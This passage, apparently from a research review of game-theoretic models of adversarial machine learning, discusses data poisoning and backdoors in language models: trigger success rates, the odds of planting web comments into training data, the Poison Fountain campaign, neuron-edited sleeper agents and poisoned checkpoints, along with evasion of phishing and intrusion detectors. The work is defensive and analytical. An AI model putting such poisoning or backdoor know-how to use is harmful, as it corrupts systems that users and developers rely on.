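Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisons the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of them made over 90% of triggered attacks succeed, but in a test with 0.5% poisoned, a clean round of training on human preferences deactivated the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' work, the same kind of training only lowered the attack's success rate from 92.0% to 91.3%. The two attacks poisoned different stages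 of training and taught different behaviours, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

An attacker also has to get documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments planted on other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and multiplied three probabilities:

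$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give each attempt a 0.13% chance of success, so getting 250 documents into the data takes roughly 190,000 attempts. The strongest attack by Hu and colleagues uses 500,000 documents, which would take more than 370 million attempts, so comments are a poor route for that attack.

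Graf and colleagues didn't plant anything on live websites, and they acknowledge that protections not visible in an archived page could make the true figure lower. They also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction training. Larger models kept less of this effect but more of the triggered command. A game that gives the attacker one fixed chance of success per document can't represent both results.

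### Poison on the open web

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced material that opponents of AI are publishing now. Poison Fountain, a service launched in late 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can send AI companies' crawlers to it. Two other tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap crawlers in endless generated pages to waste their time.

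Some of this output has reached sources of training data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive, stored 564 distinct documents from three of the eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues had identified from online forums. Only 14 of these documents came from Poison Fountain. They also searched 443 million documents from FineWeb, a released training set, and found one page, produced by Nepenthes. They did not train any models on the material, so this is a real campaign with no known effect.

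| Evidence | Who placed the poison | Did it reach training data? | Did it change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter chatbot | Ordinary users | Yes | Yes, within a day |
| Tools traced by Zhang and colleagues | Developers of the tools | One page found | Unknown |
| Comments studied by Graf and colleagues | Researchers, in simulation | Estimated at 0.13% of pages | Yes, but most of the effect faded in the larger models |
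| Experiments by Souly and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers put it there | Yes |
| Experiments by Hu and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers put it there | Yes |

The Poison Fountain campaign fits the standard models badly because its attacker is several parties. The developer writes the generator and wrote more than half of the posts in the campaign's forum, while site owners choose whether to serve the output. The developer announced 11 new versions in five months, and each took effect without any action by the site owners.

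The participants want to resist data collection, so lowering the chance that poison gets through may not deter them. A protester who values the act itself is rewarded even if a filter removes every document. This case fits well with the assumption by Dritsoula and colleagues that attackers keep their reward after detection.

The attackers also lack feedback. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, so participants can hardly check whether the poison works. In about 40% of the forum's threads someone claims that it does, and in 16% someone doubts it.

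One round of the game has three moves: the defender publishes a filter, the attacker responds, and the defender inspects the result. The filter comes first because several curation pipelines are public, and Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who tests material against them before posting it. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker chooses the poison. A game that stops after the attacker's response leaves out this inspection, which may be the defender's best chance of finding the poison.

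### Harm that gives no signal

In the repeated games, the operator updates its beliefs after each round, but testing a poisoned model may give it no evidence to update on. Each test result multiplies the odds of poisoning by some factor, as alarms did for a returning account. A backdoored model behaves like a clean one until the trigger appears, so if none of the tests contains the trigger, every factor is close to 1 and even a thousand good results barely change the operator's belief.

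The measurements by Hu and colleagues come close to this extreme. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command. On trigger-free versions of the attack prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Even at 0.06%, a tester would need about 1,150 samples from the right kind of task for a 50% chance of seeing the command at least once. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also describes such models as behaving normally under almost all conditions.

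Filters on the training data can be just as uninformative. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public pipeline for selecting training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds that a file came from Poison Fountain by only 6.4/5.0, or about 1.3. An alarm in the website's signalling game multiplied the odds by 8. The pipeline checks the form of code, not whether it is correct, so about the same share of files contained errors after filtering.

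Delay does further damage even when the harm eventually shows. In the earlier trimming example, an extreme attack earned the adversary 6 in a round, restraint earned 1, and strict trimming left it with 0. If the collector needs $k$ rounds to notice an attack, the adversary earns 6 in each of them before the punishment starts. Restraint then pays only if

$$d^k\ge\frac56,$$

where $d$ is the adversary's discount factor. Immediate detection requires a $d$ of 0.83, but detection after six rounds requires 0.97, and after twelve, 0.985. If the harm never becomes visible, no amount of patience is enough and the threat of punishment is empty.

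A defence trained by reinforcement learning has a related problem. If poison does its damage a year after it enters the data and each simulated game lasts six months, the damage never reduces the defence's reward, so the defence learns to screen leniently. The modeller has to make the games longer than the delay, which requires estimating the delay.

Victims may also fail to connect the harm with its cause. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which a finance director's AI assistant recommends a particular supplier. Weeks earlier, the director had clicked a button to summarise a blog post, and this had manipulated the assistant. The attack does not poison training data, but a log of recent events would be as useless for finding the cause as it would be if the training data had been poisoned.

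### Attacks that never touch the training set

In a game about screening training data, the attacker can only change the data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report Microsoft published in November, discusses supply-chain attacks on coding agents that use poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved models that other developers build on. Either can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Screening every training example doesn't protect a developer who starts from a poisoned checkpoint.

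Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a laboratory attack that gave a capable agent a hidden backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

The same research suggests a partial solution to the missing signal. Advanced AI agents could find the unusual edits by examining the model, which would give the operator evidence before any harm occurs. In a game, inspection is an extra action for the defender that uses resources and has its own rates of missed attacks and false alarms. The modeller needs those rates for the kind of backdoor being modelled, since a method that finds edited neurons may not find behaviour learned from half a million documents.

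### Evasion in service

Evasion has left more evidence than poisoning because spam, phishing and malware filters have faced financially motivated attackers for decades. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. Many research attacks instead use gradients, which show which small changes to an input would alter a classifier's score the most. Apruzzese and colleagues found no case involving such an attack in a public database of AI incidents.

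Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, it was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to review. They report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that some attackers compute gradients.

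Later studies of other filters mostly agree with them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders can't see how such a system works and usually can't query it, so the most practical attack is a simple change made blindly. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even harder when the detector keeps changing. However, frequent retraining also gives attackers more chances to poison the data.

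The field evidence is compatible with the assumption that attackers choose the action with the highest payoff. Someone who reuses an old trick because it still works and takes five minutes may be playing a best response once the payoff includes labour. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly treats an attacker who works by trial and error as following much the same strategy as one who uses gradients, but picking candidate changes at random. The evidence counts mainly against models in which attackers tailor every input to one particular filter.

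The number of queries may be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. The submission dates show that an attack with fewer queries isn't necessarily faster, though they don't show how many hours each team worked.

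A modeller can include labour in Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula by adding the term $h\,w$, where $h$ is the hours of work and $w$ is the value of an hour. If a query costs one cent and an hour is worth €30, the 288 queries that separated the two teams cost €2.88, less than the value of six minutes' work. Researchers seldom collect such figures. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in money, and none of the three included people's time.

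Attackers also rarely face a classifier on its own. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and uses machine learning for only part of the work. The upper layers block attacks at scale, and few events reach the last one. If each layer independently let through 40% of attacks, only 2.6% would pass all four, so a game that modelled only the last layer would overstate the attacker's chance of success about sixteenfold. Real layers probably share some weaknesses, which would make the overstatement smaller. The detector's response is also delayed and reflects several layers, so senders may not learn which part of their message got it blocked, or even that a classifier was involved.

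### Inputs that must still work

An attacker who has chosen which features to change still has to turn those changes into a program that runs, a page that loads or a message that persuades somebody. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) makes this a condition for counting a change of features as an attack. On the website, an algorithm might recommend removing every link and making the account three years older, but the fraud may need its link to make money, and the attacker can't age an account overnight. Features also depend on each other. For example, splitting one suspicious network connection into several smaller ones changes the number, size and timing of the connections together.

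Including impossible attacks in a model can make the defence worse. In the earlier game with two attacks and two filters, the operator did best by using filter 1 for 40% of the time, which held both attacks to a 40% success rate. Suppose that attack 2 is impossible in practice because no working fraud has those features. The operator should then use filter 1 all the time, which holds attack 1 to a 10% success rate instead of 40%.

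Some changes take an attacker more effort than others. *PhishLang* (2024) tests its phishing detector against edits to a page's code that leave its appearance and purpose intact. An attacker makes some of these edits once and adjusts others over several rounds, guided by the detector's score. The second kind takes much more effort if the detector doesn't reveal a score, so a model should set the effort for each kind separately.

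Attackers can also make changes that no feature list includes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) cites a report that phishing campaigns put their pages behind CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that tell people from programs. Automated scanners can't get past these puzzles, so the classifier never receives the pages. It makes no error, and hardening it against disguised pages would not help.

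### Linking attempts to attackers

The two-filter example assumed that the operator could follow one attacker through five tries. Real logs record accounts, which are hard to link to a particular attacker because attackers use disposable identities and share tools. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes phishing kits, ready-made templates that let people with little skill launch large campaigns. Unconnected criminals may therefore produce similar pages, and a single criminal may produce pages that look different.

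This matters because a mixed population can hide learning. Suppose that half of the website's attackers are skilled and succeed on 50% of first tries, while the other half succeed on 10%. The average is 30%. Everyone who fails learns from it and tries again, and the success rate rises to 60% for skilled attackers and 15% for unskilled ones. But most of those still trying are unskilled, because more of the skilled ones have already succeeded and left. The overall success rate on second tries is therefore only 31%, so the operator could easily conclude that nobody learns.

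Some attackers practise offline, as those in the GAO case did, so the operator's logs don't record how they learned. The operator may see only one fully developed new disguise and treat it as a lucky first try.

Measurements of the attackers' speed can also go out of date. idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026) describes a game-theoretic study of software patching, in which the system starts to oscillate if attackers find new flaws faster than users install updates. Christoph Landolt, one of the researchers, cites a tracking site that at one point listed the time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack as 2.3 years in 2018 and about 10 hours in 2026. Evading a filter is a different task from exploiting a software flaw, but an operator who measured attackers' speed two years ago should measure it again.

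### What modellers can repair

Game theorists have answers to many of these objections. Each one repairs a particular failure and requires particular data.

A model can represent uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs by giving the attacker several possible types, such as fraudster and protester, or by using adversarial risk analysis to put probabilities on what the attacker wants. Both methods need evidence about the attacker's motives, the price of accounts and the hours an attack takes. The website's operator can look up the price and estimate the hours by having its own staff attempt an attack, but can probably only guess at the motives. Neither method helps when the attacker uses a move that the model leaves out.

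**Bounded rationality.** The modeller can assume that attackers usually choose well but sometimes don't. A common version gives action $a$ against defence $d$ the probability

$$P(a\mid d)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a,d)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a',d)}},$$

where $u$ is the attacker's payoff and $\lambda$, as in Kinsey's model, measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. Applied to the website's payoff table, with a loss of €3 per blocked fraud, the formula gives these results.

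| Attacker's precision, $\lambda$ per euro | Operator's loss, strict filter | Operator's loss, lenient filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €28.00 | €27.60 | Lenient, barely |
| 0.1 | €30.29 | €37.31 | Strict |
| 1 | €37.87 | €35.74 | Lenient |
| Always the best response | €38.00 | €35.60 | Lenient |

The recommendation reverses when attackers are careless, because they make two mistakes that favour the strict filter. At $\lambda=0.1$, they often stay away from the strict filter although disguised frauds would earn them €5, and they often send bold frauds past the lenient filter although disguised frauds would earn more.

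To estimate $\lambda$, the operator needs an independent estimate of the payoffs and a record of what attackers did under at least two policies. Its logs alone aren't enough, because doubling every payoff and halving $\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a careless attacker with a lot at stake looks the same as a careful one with little at stake. As Kinsey showed, a single deceptive attacker can distort the estimate of $\lambda$.

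In a model with partial observation, poisoning is a hidden state, and the operator estimates its probability instead of assuming that each round ends with a known result. This solves the problem of delayed feedback if the operator knows how likely each observation is in each state. Random audits are one way to find out. Suppose that 0.5% of published submissions are poisoned and that moderators recognise 80% of the poisoned ones they read. Reviewing about 750 submissions then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A website that handles 10,000 submissions a month could feasibly review that many.

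The same method fails for a language model's training data. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens. If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in a million. Even if reviewers recognised poison every time, they would have to read about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. Automated reviewers are less reliable than human ones. Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with human judgements ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.92.

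A formal treatment of partial observation doesn't give the operator new evidence. If a clean model and a poisoned one pass every available test equally often, the test results don't change the operator's estimate of the probability that the model is poisoned. The operator then has to either get other evidence, for example by inspecting the model or checking where its data came from, or limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger was.

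**Populations of attackers.** A model can replace the single opponent with a mixture of groups that differ in skill, motive and persistence. In the example of hidden learning, this would distinguish attackers improving from skilled attackers leaving early. To fit such a model, the operator needs sequences of attempts linked to one person or group, perhaps through payment details or shared infrastructure, and an estimate of how often those links are wrong. An operator without such links can still fit a mixture, but several mixtures may match the website's totals equally well.

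Under all four replies, the modeller still has to decide which moves exist. The phishing detector's failures suggest that the largest missing category may be ordinary change that no opponent causes. A model can include such change as a chance move. To set its probability, the operator should keep dated samples of the cases that confused the filter and record how many resembled nothing seen before.

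### The assumptions and their repairs

| Assumption | Real condition | Consequence for the model | Repair, and the data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable players | Crowds, shared kits, many accounts, separate tool makers and users | The model mistakes many people for one learner, or one for many, and threats miss their target | A population of types; linked attempts and the error rate of the links |
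| Visible rounds | Attackers rehearse elsewhere, and some detectors accept no outside queries | Counted attempts miss the ones in which attackers learn | Hidden rounds; dated attacks and the time from each filter change to the next new disguise |
| Timely feedback | Harm waits for training or a trigger | Beliefs don't change, and punishment comes too late to deter | Partial observation with audits and model inspection; detection rates and delays |
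| Known payoffs | Motives range from money to protest, and few people measure labour | Deterrence fails, or the operator pays for more than it needs | Probabilities over payoffs; account prices, hours of work, evidence of motive |
| Optimising attackers | Many reuse cheap tricks and never study the filter | The model may recommend the wrong filter | Bounded rationality; choices under at least two policies and an outside estimate of payoffs |
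| A fixed set of moves | Edited models, bad checkpoints, pages hidden from scanners, natural change | The equilibrium protects only against listed attacks | Regular searches for new attacks and a chance move for natural change; the rate of unfamiliar cases |
| Freely changeable inputs | Programs must run and frauds must persuade | The defence guards against impossible attacks at the expense of real ones | Only changes that testers have built and run; their cost in hours |
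| Poison measured as a share of the data | For some backdoors, the number of documents matters more | The model understates the risk to large training sets | A count for each behaviour; the chance that a planted document reaches training and that its effect survives later stages |
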